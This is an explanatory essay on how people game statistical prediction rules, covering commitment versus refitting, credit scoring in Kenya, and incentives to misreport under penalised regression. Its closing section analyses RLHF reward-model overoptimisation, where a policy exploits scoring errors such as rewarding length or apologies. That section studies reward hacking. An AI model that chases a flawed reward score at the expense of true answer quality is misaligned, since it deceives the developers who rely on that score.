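The classroom in the first section is an example of this model, with cramming as the manipulation. A steeper rule makes x depend more on γ, so the designer learns less about η from x. This happens because people differ in gaming ability, γ. If everyone had the same γ, the designer could use w₀ to subtract the common amount and recover η exactly.

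Frankel and Kartik split the designer's average squared error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if the designer used the line that best fits the data people produce under the rule. Misallocation is the additional error from using a different line.

Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and m = 1. A person with a negative γ moves away from what the rule rewards. The best-fitting slope for data produced under a slope of w is then 1/(1 + w²). The information loss is w²/(1 + w²), and the total loss is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

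| Rule | Slope w | Information loss | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Committed (Stackelberg) | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed point | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The naive designer fits the rule to data collected before anyone had a reason to game the rule. In those data x equals η, so the best slope is 1. Once people respond, this rule does no better than one that ignores the data.

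Misallocation is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so cutting the slope by 0.01 raises misallocation by only about 0.0004. The same cut lowers information loss by about 0.0064, so the designer gains by going below the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed slope is always positive and below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between η and γ.

The difference may be modest. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the committed slope is never less than about 79% of the fixed-point slope, and in the example, commitment lowers the loss by only 9%. Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from accounting for manipulation at all.

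Commitment can matter much more when η and γ are negatively correlated, as they might be if sellers who pay for fake reviews also tend to have worse products. In an extreme case, the correlation is close to −1 and the spread of m·γ is just over a quarter of the spread of η. The only fixed point then has a slope near 4. At that slope, manipulation erases nearly all the differences in x, so the fixed point does barely better than ignoring the data. A committed slope near 2 removes nearly all the error. The best rule is therefore flatter than the fixed point but can still be steeper than the naive rule, which has a slope of 1.

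### Shrinkage that more data doesn't remove

Ridge regression shrinks estimates because samples are small and noisy, so the best penalty per observation falls toward zero as the sample grows. The designer in Frankel and Kartik's model has no sampling error, since the calculation uses the exact variances of η and γ. The best committed slope in the example would therefore still be 0.590 with a million people in the data.

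Cross-validation wouldn't find it either, because the held-out people have responded to the same rule as everyone else. It would choose a slope of 1 on data from before anyone gamed the rule, 0.682 on data from the fixed point, and 0.742 on data from people responding to the committed rule.

The loss is still squared bias plus variance. For a person with natural action η, the average allocation is w·η, so squared bias averages (1 − w)² across people. The variance comes from gaming and equals w⁴. If the noise in x had a fixed variance v, the variance of the allocation would be v·w², but here v equals w². A designer who refits takes v as given, while a designer who commits also counts the reduction in v from lowering w. Moving from the fixed point to the committed rule raises squared bias from 0.10 to 0.17 and lowers variance from 0.22 to 0.12.

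This points in the opposite direction from the lower-bias result of Wang and colleagues, where λ doesn't affect how noisy the ratings are. A shopping site could face both problems. It has a reason to lower λ if sellers redesign their products to suit its estimates, and a reason to put less weight on reviews if sellers buy fake ones.

Commitment helps less when the data also contain ordinary noise. Suppose the designer also measures x with an error of variance 1, unrelated to gaming. The fixed-point slope falls to 0.453 and the committed slope to 0.424, and commitment now lowers the loss by only about half a percent. Because of the noise, the designer already uses a fairly flat rule, so people have less reason to game.

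Noise in people's responses, by contrast, can make flattening useful even when everyone is equally good at gaming. Suppose everyone has a gaming ability of 1 but misjudges the slope by a random error that is proportional to the slope and varies from person to person. If the proportional error has a variance of 1, the designer faces exactly the problem in the table after adjusting the intercept.

### Refitting that never settles

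Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to the rule. In Frankel and Kartik's model with uncorrelated η and γ, each refit close to the fixed point multiplies the remaining gap by −2(1 − w), where w is the fixed-point slope, so the gap shrinks only if w is above one half. At w = 0.682, each refit overshoots the fixed point but leaves the gap about a third smaller.

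If gaming ability has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the fixed-point slope is 0.40, but a designer who starts nearby and keeps refitting ends up alternating between slopes of about 0.87 and 0.13. After a year with a slope of 0.13, the data look trustworthy, so the designer puts a lot of weight on them. People then game heavily, and the designer puts little weight on the data again. The average loss over the cycle is about 3, three times the loss from ignoring the data. Committing to a slope of one third would reduce the loss to 0.56.

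Björkegren and colleagues find a similar cycle in a simulation with three behaviours, where the one that best predicts the outcome is also the easiest to fake. Ordinary least squares has a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 after people respond. Even after 1,000 rounds of refitting, the error alternates between about 8,400 and 1,100. A rule that anticipates the response has a much higher error on the training data, 7.3, but an error of only 6.9 after people respond. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to make manipulation very damaging, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real applications.

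### Lenders who read the same credit record

Frankel and Kartik interpret the fixed point in two ways. It could be where a single large company, such as a search engine, ends up if it keeps refitting, or it could be the outcome of a competitive market. If there are many banks, one that underweights credit data is at a disadvantage, and it is too small to change how borrowers behave. They suggest that college admissions could become less accurate as colleges compete more, because each college would make full use of test scores.

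They don't model the competitors separately, but a small extension of the example does. Suppose n lenders read the same credit record, borrowers respond to the average slope of the lenders' rules, and each lender cares only about accuracy. A lender that lowers its own slope by 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.1/n, so it bears all of the resulting misallocation but gets only part of the benefit from cleaner data. The equilibrium slope w solves w + (1 + 1/n)·w³ = 1.

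| Number of lenders | Slope | Loss for each lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.310 |
| Very many | 0.682 | 0.318 |

If many lenders agreed to use 0.590, any one of them could cut its loss to 0.258 by switching to 0.742, so the agreement would be hard to sustain. As lenders abandoned it, borrowers would game their data more and every lender's predictions would get worse. Frankel and Kartik point out that either government intervention or collusion among lenders could improve accuracy here.

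Competition therefore leads to less shrinkage, as it did in the prediction contest between two firms. Customers benefited from that contest because they got the better of two independent predictions, whereas competing lenders damage a source of information that they all share. The conclusion depends on that sharing, because a lender with data that no other lender uses, such as records from its own app, has the same reason to commit as a monopolist.

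### When a steeper rule is better

The flattening result assumes that people choose how much to manipulate and that a stronger incentive makes their actions less informative. Gamba and Hennessy change the first assumption. In their model, a lender sets interest rates by predicting default from a figure that borrowers can inflate. In one version, each borrower either inflates the figure by a fixed amount or leaves it alone, and the cost of inflating it varies randomly across borrowers.

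The data are then as informative when every borrower manipulates as when none does, because the lender can subtract the fixed amount. They are least informative when only some borrowers manipulate. If the honest figure predicts repayment only weakly, few borrowers manipulate it, and the lender does best with a flatter rule that discourages them. If it predicts repayment strongly, many borrowers already manipulate it, and the lender does best with a steeper rule that encourages the rest to do the same.

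A simplified example in Frankel and Kartik's terms shows how large the difference can be. Suppose manipulation adds exactly 1 to x, its cost is spread evenly across people from 0 to 1.2, and η has variance 1. At the fixed-point slope of 0.82, about 69% of people manipulate and the loss is 0.18. At a slope of 1.2, everyone manipulates, so the designer can recover η, and the only loss is 0.04 from using too steep a rule. If costs were spread from 0 to 3 instead, making everyone manipulate would require a slope of 3, which would be far too steep. The best slope would then be 0.80, slightly below the fixed point of 0.83.

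With quadratic costs, where borrowers choose how much to manipulate, the leader's rule and the fixed point are almost identical in Gamba and Hennessy's numerical examples. Commitment therefore helps a lender little in that version of their model, even though the costs have the same form as in Frankel and Kartik's. One difference is that the benefit from a better score isn't constant in Gamba and Hennessy's model, since a borrower who already looks safe gets only a small further cut in the interest rate.

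The designer may also value what looks like gaming. A student's ability to study for a test could help in later courses, so a college might want to match its allocation to a mixture of η and γ. With m = 1 and no correlation, Frankel and Kartik's formula puts the best slope above the fixed point once γ has more than about 38% of the weight. With equal weights and variances of 1, the fixed point is 0.590 and the best slope is 0.630. A steeper rule makes x less informative about η but more informative about γ.

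People may also change the true outcome along with the data. Suppose half of the extra test score from cramming reflects real learning, and the college wants to match ability after that learning. In the worked example, the fixed-point slope rises to 0.80 and the best committed slope to 0.78. If all of the extra score reflects real learning, the naive slope of 1 makes no errors, because a higher score then always means higher ability. The college has a reason to choose an even steeper slope if it also values learning for its own sake, or a flatter one if it takes into account the effort students waste on cramming.

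In some markets, manipulation causes no information loss. In Michael Spence's classic signalling model, people with higher types find it easier to take higher actions, and they differ in no other way. In equilibrium each type takes a different action, so the designer can identify everyone despite the manipulation, and commitment can't improve accuracy. This no longer holds if actions have an upper limit. Once many students get full marks on a test, the test can't separate them, and Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that flattening can help again.

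### Choosing which coefficients to shrink

When a rule uses several kinds of data, the designer has to decide which coefficients to shrink, and a uniform penalty can shrink the wrong ones. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a rule based on two behaviours, with coefficients of 1.4 and 1, where the first behaviour is eight times easier to change. As λ rises, the lasso drops the second behaviour before the first because it is the weaker predictor in unmanipulated data, which leaves the rule entirely dependent on the behaviour that is easier to fake.

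Their own method first estimates how hard each behaviour is to change and how much that difficulty varies between people. It then looks for the coefficients that minimise squared error on the behaviour people would choose in response to them. Behaviours that are easy to change usually lose weight, but a behaviour's weight can rise if the people the designer wants to reward are also the ones who find it easiest to change.

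Leaving out everything that people can easily manipulate would be simpler, but it can discard so much useful information that predictions get worse. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found this in simulations.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya often use records of applicants' phone use to decide on small loans, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. The researchers built an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions of characteristics such as income and intelligence.

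The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, people received a flat payment, so the app recorded their normal behaviour.
- In simple weeks, the app rewarded or penalised one randomly chosen behaviour. For example, it might pay 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit.
- In complex weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

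In the simple weeks, some behaviours were much easier to manipulate than others. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to a given reward as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then trained two rules for each characteristic. One was an ordinary lasso fitted to normal behaviour, and the other anticipated manipulation. Both used the same lasso penalty and at most three behaviours, so the difference between them doesn't come from a stronger general penalty. These were the rules for income, in US cents per call or text:

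| Behaviour | Ordinary lasso | Anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The weight on outgoing texts, the easiest of these to change, falls by almost three quarters, while the weight on outgoing calls falls by only 13%.

In the complex weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules. They also varied whether people saw the formula or were told only what the app was predicting. The table gives the typical error in payments (root mean squared error, in dollars) across all the characteristics.

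| | Ordinary lasso | Anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from normal behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted if people see the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the lasso formula raised its error by 23%. When people could see the formula, the rule that anticipated manipulation had 11% less error than the lasso, and only 9% more than the lasso had when its formula was hidden. Hiding the formula protected the lasso fairly well, partly because people guessed badly what it rewarded. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula, but about 61% went in the opposite direction when they couldn't.

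The pooled results rest on about 1,250 person-weeks for each rule when people were shown the formula. The results for income alone rest on only 90 person-weeks for one rule and 74 for the other, and the $0.19 gap between them is about the size of the standard error on each figure. The rules in the experiment also used preliminary cost estimates, and some early ones contained a programming error. The researchers calculate that the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

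The behavioural model predicted an error of 7.78 for the lasso, but the actual error was 4.64. Its prediction for the rule designed to anticipate manipulation was close. A designer who used the model to decide whether to adjust for manipulation would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit, though the adjustment still helped.

The experiment compares the new rule with a naive one, so it is good evidence for taking manipulation into account. It is weaker evidence for Frankel and Kartik's claim that a designer should go beyond the fixed point, because no group faced a rule that the researchers had repeatedly refitted. The earlier version of the study simulates such a rule using the costs measured in Kenya. After about four rounds of refitting, the rule does nearly as well as the one that anticipates manipulation. Its accuracy then falls slightly for income, while for intelligence it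 ends up lower than before any refitting.

Measuring these costs took months of randomised payments, which many lenders couldn't afford. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) therefore tried asking people how others would respond to rewards. The 171 answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they use the costs estimated from the survey to build new rules and predict how those rules would perform if people saw the formula. For income, the predicted error is $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the lasso and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. For intelligence, the survey-based rule is no better than the lasso.

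## Data suppliers who also want an accurate estimate

The borrowers in the previous section inflate their data to get a better score than they deserve, but a patient who tells a dosing program whether they smoke wants the right dose, as does the program's designer. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2019) shows that the patient may still do better by lying.

### A patient who gains by lying

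Suppose the program learns from the ideal doses of two other people, one smoker and one non-smoker, each measured with error. To avoid overfitting, it runs a regression with a fixed penalty c₀ for including smoking. If the regression leaves out smoking, it predicts the average of the two measured doses for everyone. If it includes smoking, it predicts each group's own measured dose, which lowers the sum of squared residuals by half the squared difference between the two measured doses. The program therefore includes smoking only when that reduction is at least c₀.

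The true ideal dose is 10 for non-smokers and 11 for smokers. Each measurement is 1 too low with probability 75% and 3 too high with probability 25%, so the errors average zero. With c₀ = 8, the program uses smoking status only if the two measurements differ by at least 4.

| Measured doses (non-smoker, smoker) | Chance | Does the program use smoking? | Smoker's squared error, honest | Smoker's squared error, lying |
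|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 56% | No | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 13, 14 | 6% | No | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 13, 10 | 19% | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9, 14 | 19% | Yes | 9 | 4 |

The smoker's answer matters only in the last row, where the program uses smoking because noise has exaggerated its effect from 1 to 5. An honest smoker gets an estimate of 14, while one who claims not to smoke gets 9, which is closer to 11. Lying lowers the smoker's average squared error from 3.39 to 2.45. Non-smokers have no reason to lie.

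Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The patient doesn't see the program's data, but can work out that their answer will count only when the estimated effect is large, and that a large estimate is probably an overestimate.

The lasso can cause the same problem. If its penalty dropped smoking in the same three cases, the doses in the last row would be 11 and 12, and the smoker would get exactly the right dose by lying.

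### When honesty is safe

The problem arises only when there is both noise and a penalty. Without noise, the penalty may shrink the effect of smoking but never reverses it, so the smoker's dose is at least as close to 11 as the non-smoker's. Without a penalty, the honest smoker's squared error is 3 on average, and lying raises it to 4 by adding a bias of 1.

The second result requires equal sample sizes. If the program had data on 100 non-smokers and only one smoker, unpenalised regression would still give an honest smoker an average squared error of 3, but a smoker who lied would have an error of only 1.03. Lying here is a crude form of regularisation, because the smoker accepts some bias to avoid a very noisy estimate. A ridge penalty of λ = 3 on the smoking coefficient does this better. It gives an honest smoker an error of about 0.77, compared with 1.01 for one who lies, so the penalty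 removes the reason to lie in this case, although penalties can create one in others.

Eliaz and Spiegler prove that, when the samples are equal in size, people also can't gain by lying if the noise is symmetric. Suppose the errors above were instead 1.73 or −1.73 with equal probability, which would leave their variance the same. When the program used smoking, a smoker would have a squared error of 3 after telling the truth and about 7.5 after lying. The estimated effect would still be too large, but not by enough for the smoker to gain by lying.

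More data don't necessarily solve the problem if the noise is skewed and the charge per observation stays fixed. In the limit, a smoker gains by lying if the true effect of smoking is below

c₀ / (√(2c₀) + 2d/(d − 1))

where d is the size of the positive error, here 3. With c₀ = 8 this is 1.14, so a smoker whose ideal dose is only 1 higher should still lie. But the result is about what happens if the program uses smoking, and that soon becomes very unlikely. With ten people in each group, the chance is about 3 in 100,000, so the average gain from lying is negligible. Analysts also usually lower the penalty per observation as samples grow. Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether they lower it fast enough to keep people honest.

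### Several traits

When people report several traits to the program, they can benefit from lying even if the data has no noise. Suppose the program drops any trait that changes the ideal dose by less than 1, and it has precise data on equal numbers of people with every combination of three traits. The first trait raises the ideal dose by 1.1, and the other two each lower it by 0.9, so the program keeps only the first. Someone with none of the traits should get 10 but gets 9.1, because the average effect of the two dropped traits is included in everyone's dose. If this person claims to have the first trait, they get 10.2, which is closer to their ideal dose.

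In *On incentive-compatible estimators*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) study this case with normal noise and equal samples. They call an estimator incentive-compatible if nobody gains by lying, whatever they believe about the true effects. Least squares meets this condition, but no penalised regression that drops variables does when there are two or more traits.

The beliefs that lead users to lie are often ordinary. Suppose a website predicts how many hours of sport a user wants to watch, and each of ten cookies on the user's computer adds one hour. Half of users have any given cookie, so the average user wants five hours. A penalty halves every coefficient, which pulls predictions toward this average. A user with one cookie wants one hour, but the website predicts three. Deleting the cookie lowers the prediction to 2.5, which partly undoes the shrinkage. A user with five cookies gets the right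 prediction and has no reason to delete any. Eliaz and Spiegler show more generally that when users expect all traits to have similar effects, only those with relatively few cookies may gain by deleting them.

This example uses a ridge penalty, which never drops a variable. Eliaz and Spiegler's remark that ridge alone gives no incentive to lie is true only for a single trait. Their general condition for honest reporting implies that the user with one cookie gains by lying, even if the noise is normally distributed.

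The incentive to misreport disappears if the prediction is the posterior mean under the user's own beliefs, since the user then expects any other prediction to be less accurate. Ridge toward zero meets this condition if those beliefs match the prior that λ implies. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that the incentive also disappears under weaker conditions, where the user's beliefs about each effect are independent and symmetric around zero. In the cookie example, users know that the effects are all close to 1, so the website could remove the incentive by shrinking the coefficients toward 1. Similarly, a platform with competing creators could avoid distortion by shrinking toward the average user.

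### Lasso with many observations

Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, ask when people can safely be honest with a lasso fitted to a large sample, including one with more traits than observations. They prove that it is enough for λ to stay above

P^(1/16) / √s

where s is the number of traits that really matter and P is the probability that the sample is unusually misleading. The model must also be sparse, so that s^(3/2) × √(ln p / n) approaches zero, where p is the number of traits and n the number of observations.

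Caner and Eliaz explain that λ needs a lower limit because a small λ lets in many irrelevant traits, and a user who expects this can gain by reporting zero for them. In the dosing example, by contrast, the penalty caused the problem. Caner and Eliaz's λ must also fall toward zero as the sample grows, whereas the charge per observation in the earlier example was fixed. The best policy for honesty is therefore a moderate penalty that falls, but not too fast.

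The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller λ might also work. They are demanding. With 20 relevant traits out of 500 and 400 observations, the quantity that should approach zero is about 11, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about five million observations. The proof also shows only that any gain from lying vanishes in the limit, so small gains are still possible in real samples.

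In Caner and Eliaz's simulations with these numbers, honest reporting gives an average squared error of 24.4. Shifting every reported trait by 5 raises the error to 334, and shifting each by 0.2 raises it to 24.7. These results are only weak evidence that nobody would gain by lying, because a user trying to manipulate the prediction would probably misreport only a few carefully chosen traits.

The simulations also use a very heavy penalty. Caner and Eliaz replace P with an upper bound of more than 2, although a probability can't exceed 1, and this pushes λ above 1. The lasso's error is only about a quarter lower than the error of about 33 from predicting zero for everyone, whereas least squares on the 20 relevant traits would leave an error of about 0.1. Honesty is worth much less to users if it requires such a poor estimate. The published version, *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (2024),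 extends the theory to some nonlinear models.

### Whether people find the right lie

A patient who makes the opposite mistake to the model selection curse, lying when honesty is better, gets a worse dose. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, Hagenbach and Salas (2025) test how well people handle a simpler problem. Their 970 online participants answered six questions about themselves, each with two possible answers, then tried to stop an algorithm from guessing one of the answers. They could hide answers but couldn't lie. The algorithm was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each disclosed answer as an independent clue, and the researchers had trained it on about 500 other people.

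Participants started each round with £3.20. They lost 20 pence for each answer they hid, plus £2 times the probability that the algorithm assigned to the true answer, so hiding an extra answer was worthwhile only if it lowered that probability by more than 10 percentage points. For example, when the algorithm was guessing whether they were married, married people with children could earn the most by hiding both facts. Unmarried people with children could earn the most by revealing that they had children, because this misled the algorithm.

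Participants chose the best strategy in only 34% of rounds. Telling them that the algorithm used correlations between answers lowered the share from 37% to 31%. When the algorithm was predicting their favourite ice cream, which correlated with almost nothing else, the explanation lowered the share from 50% to 37%, as people hid answers that revealed nothing about it. When it was predicting their views on nuclear power, the explanation raised the share of people who noticed a link with gender from 21% to 32%, but they played no better overall, since many still didn't work out in which direction the link skewed the prediction.

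These participants wanted the algorithm to fail, so the experiment measures their skill at manipulation, not whether people lie to a program designed to help them. The model selection curse is harder to spot than a link between marriage and children, because users have to think about skewed noise in data they can't see. Few people are likely to work out by reasoning which lie would help them. They might still find it by trial and error, which the experiment ruled out by giving no feedback between rounds. A user can delete cookies and see whether the recommendations improve, and Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that firms could sell advice on what to report.

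### Suppliers who choose how precise to be

Unlike the patients above, some people supply the training data. They can have another reason to misreport if each wants the estimate to be accurate for themselves. Suppose three people who share an office report their ideal temperatures as 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the thermostat uses the average, 21. The third person can get 25 by reporting 37. Using the median, 20, removes this incentive but raises the sum of squared errors from 26 to 29. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) studies this tradeoff between accuracy and honesty for regressions with many predictors.

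Suppliers may take too little care with their data even when they report honestly and agree on what to estimate. In *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources*, Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) study suppliers who all benefit from an accurate estimate but individually bear the burden of making their own data precise. When precision (1 divided by the variance of the noise) is fixed, generalised least squares, which gives more weight to more precise observations, has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator. Gast and colleagues show that this is not always true when suppliers choose their precision.

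Suppose two laboratories measure the same quantity. Laboratory B has an old instrument with a precision of 1 that it can't improve. Laboratory A can choose any precision q at a cost of q/4, and wants to minimise this cost plus the variance of the combined estimate.

| Weighting rule | Weight on A | A's precision | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised least squares | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
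| Weight announced in advance | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Generalised least squares, after A has chosen 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.40 |

Under generalised least squares, A chooses a precision of 1 because it ignores the benefit to B. If the analyst commits to giving A more weight than its precision justifies, A's errors do more damage to the estimate, so A chooses a higher precision. The extra precision more than makes up for the imperfect weights. Like the teacher in the classroom example, the analyst has to resist refitting once the data arrive, because if A expected a return to generalised least squares, it would choose 1 again.

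The analyst gains by giving more weight to the supplier who responds more. Gast and colleagues show that generalised least squares remains best if all suppliers have the same cost function, up to a constant factor, because moving weight from one supplier to another then gains no more precision than it loses. They also derive an upper limit on how much an analyst can gain by abandoning it in other cases. Paying suppliers for precision may be simpler. Eliaz and Spiegler point to work by Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015) on payments that minimise the sum of the estimator's error and the amount paid.

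### What this means for λ

Gast and colleagues consider only unbiased estimators, but the laboratory example also works for ridge if a prior belief that the quantity has mean zero and variance 1 replaces laboratory B. With one observation, ridge gives A's measurement a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and the expected squared errors equal the variances in the table. An analyst who refits λ to A's precision settles at λ = 1, while one who commits to a λ in advance does best with λ = 1/3. As with gamed data, cross-validation wouldn't reveal that committing to 1/3 is better.

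When suppliers choose how precise their data is, giving the data more weight makes it less noisy, so the analyst should regularise less. The advice is the opposite for a lender whose applicants game their data. A platform that relies on user reviews could face both effects if, when reviews count for more, honest reviewers take more care and sellers buy more fake reviews. The best λ would then depend on which group responds more strongly.

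There is no general rule about whether to raise or lower λ when people report their own traits. In the first dosing example, smokers gain by lying when c₀ is between 0.5 and 12.5. Below that range, the program always uses smoking and honesty is best. Above it, the program never uses smoking, so the answer doesn't matter. If the samples are equal, a designer could use least squares to make honesty safe whatever users believe, but would lose the accuracy that shrinkage provides. A better shrinkage target can preserve more of that accuracy, but the designer needs to know roughly what users believe about the effects to choose one.

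## Model outputs trained against a learned reward

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the training procedure pushes the model's outputs toward whatever has a high estimated reward, whereas creators on a real platform may never notice what its estimates reward. The estimated reward comes from noisy ratings, as in Wang and colleagues' model, so their advice to use a lower λ might also apply here.

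### How training on feedback works

The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions and have it write two answers to each of many prompts.
2. Raters, who may be people or another AI model, mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Most assume that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)), so an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.
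4. They adjust the language model, now called the policy, to raise the average score of its answers.

In the last step, developers also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as

score − β × log(probability under the policy / starting probability)

The average of the log term over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β times that average is the KL penalty. If the starting model gives an answer 20% of the time and the policy always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this penalty the most popular restraint on the policy as of 2026.

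| Creator model | Training on feedback |
|---|---|
| User's true tastes | True preferences over answers |
| Ratings of the existing videos | Comparisons of the starting model's answers |
| Ridge estimate of tastes | Reward model |
| Videos that creators make in response | Policy's answers |
| λ in the ridge regression | λ on the reward model, such as a penalty on its weights |
| No counterpart | KL penalty |

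The cost of changing a video in Eilat and Rosenfeld's version is the closest equivalent to a KL penalty, but creators bear that cost and the platform doesn't set it. Developers can set both λ, which affects which answers get high scores, and β, which affects how far the policy moves toward those answers.

### What a fixed KL budget can buy

Suppose each answer has a list of features z, such as how clear and how well sourced it is. Its true value is θ·z and its score is w·z. Across the starting model's answers, the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ.

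Maximising the average score under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(w·z/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a normal distribution, this shifts the average features by Σw/β and leaves their spread unchanged. The shift has a KL divergence of wᵀΣw/2β² and raises the average true value by θᵀΣw/β. If developers choose β to make the KL divergence equal a fixed budget D, then

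true gain = √(2D) × θᵀΣw/√(wᵀΣw) = √(2D) × ‖θ‖ × cos(θ, w)

Here Σ weights both the norm and the cosine, so ‖θ‖² means θᵀΣθ. Welfare has the same form when creators compete for one user. It is the length of the taste vector times the cosine of the angle between true and estimated tastes. In both cases, only the direction of the estimate matters. Halving every score changes nothing, because developers would halve β to use up the same budget.

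Under this weighting, and across the starting model's answers, ‖θ‖ is the standard deviation of true value and the cosine is the correlation between score and true value. If the budget is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, the policy's answers improve by 1.6 standard deviations.

Developers can estimate how this correlation varies with λ from held-out ratings of the starting model's answers, so cross-validation is a sound way to choose λ here, even though the policy responds to the estimate. A developer who instead tuned λ to choose between two stock answers would be in the same position as the platform with fixed content, and the resulting λ might be far too high for training a policy.

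The penalty usually does less damage here than with creators. Suppose the earlier user has tastes of 0.8 and 0.6, and the variance of the starting answers is nine times as large on the first feature as on the second. Ten ratings then give ridge the same information as nine trend videos and one niche video. The table shows the share of the maximum gain that remains if the rating errors cancel.

| λ | Creators copy the estimate | Policy with a fixed KL budget |
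|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| very large | 0.847 | 0.977 |

Ridge shrinks the second feature's coefficient most because the starting answers vary little on that feature. For the same reason, moving far along it would use up much of a policy's KL budget, so underrating the feature does little harm. The lower-bias result still holds qualitatively, but it makes much less difference here.

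### Limits that no reward model can pass

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove two upper limits on the true gain. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The limit from D matches the formula above with a perfect correlation. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and developers know nothing about the rest.

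With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Both limits hold however developers fit the reward model, so a better λ can help developers approach the limits but not exceed them.

In the linear case with normal features and a positive correlation, the true gain never falls as D grows, but in experiments it does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted reward models to the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for people, then optimised outputs against the fitted models. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell while the fitted model's score kept rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds this pattern, called overoptimisation, across several training methods and model sizes, so at least one assumption behind the formula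 must often fail.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose only accuracy matters, but raters also reward length, giving it half as much weight as accuracy. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a reward model fitted to unlimited ratings with λ = 0 has a correlation of 0.89 with true value. A model trained against that reward uses part of its KL budget to make answers longer.

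This is statistical bias, but regularisation didn't cause it and a lower λ doesn't remove it. When the starting answers vary equally in length and accuracy, ridge shrinks both weights equally and the correlation stays at 0.89. A higher λ helps if the answers vary less in length than in accuracy, because it shrinks the unwanted weight more, and hurts if they vary more in length.

A reward model can also pick up systematic errors that nobody intended to teach it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

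### Answers that few people have rated

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The starting model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are good and worth 1, 79% are plain and worth 0, and 1% are odd and worth −1. The good and plain answers have so many ratings that the errors average out. Each odd answer has only one rating, which is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, so it scores either 2 or −4. The reward model therefore has no bias for any kind of answer at λ = 0.

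| n | Average score, λ = 0 | True value, λ = 0 | True value, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

At first, drawing more answers (a larger n) makes it more likely that at least one is good. Beyond n = 14, the growing chance of drawing an odd answer that is rated too highly by chance outweighs this benefit. At n = 1,000, the system nearly always returns such an odd answer.

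Any λ above 1 more than halves a score based on one rating but barely changes a score based on hundreds, which puts the odd answers below the good ones and stops the decline. This is the opposite of the lower-bias advice because each odd answer here has its own error and best-of-n picks out the largest, whereas in the linear case a few errors in w affect all answers together, so optimising harder doesn't make them worse.

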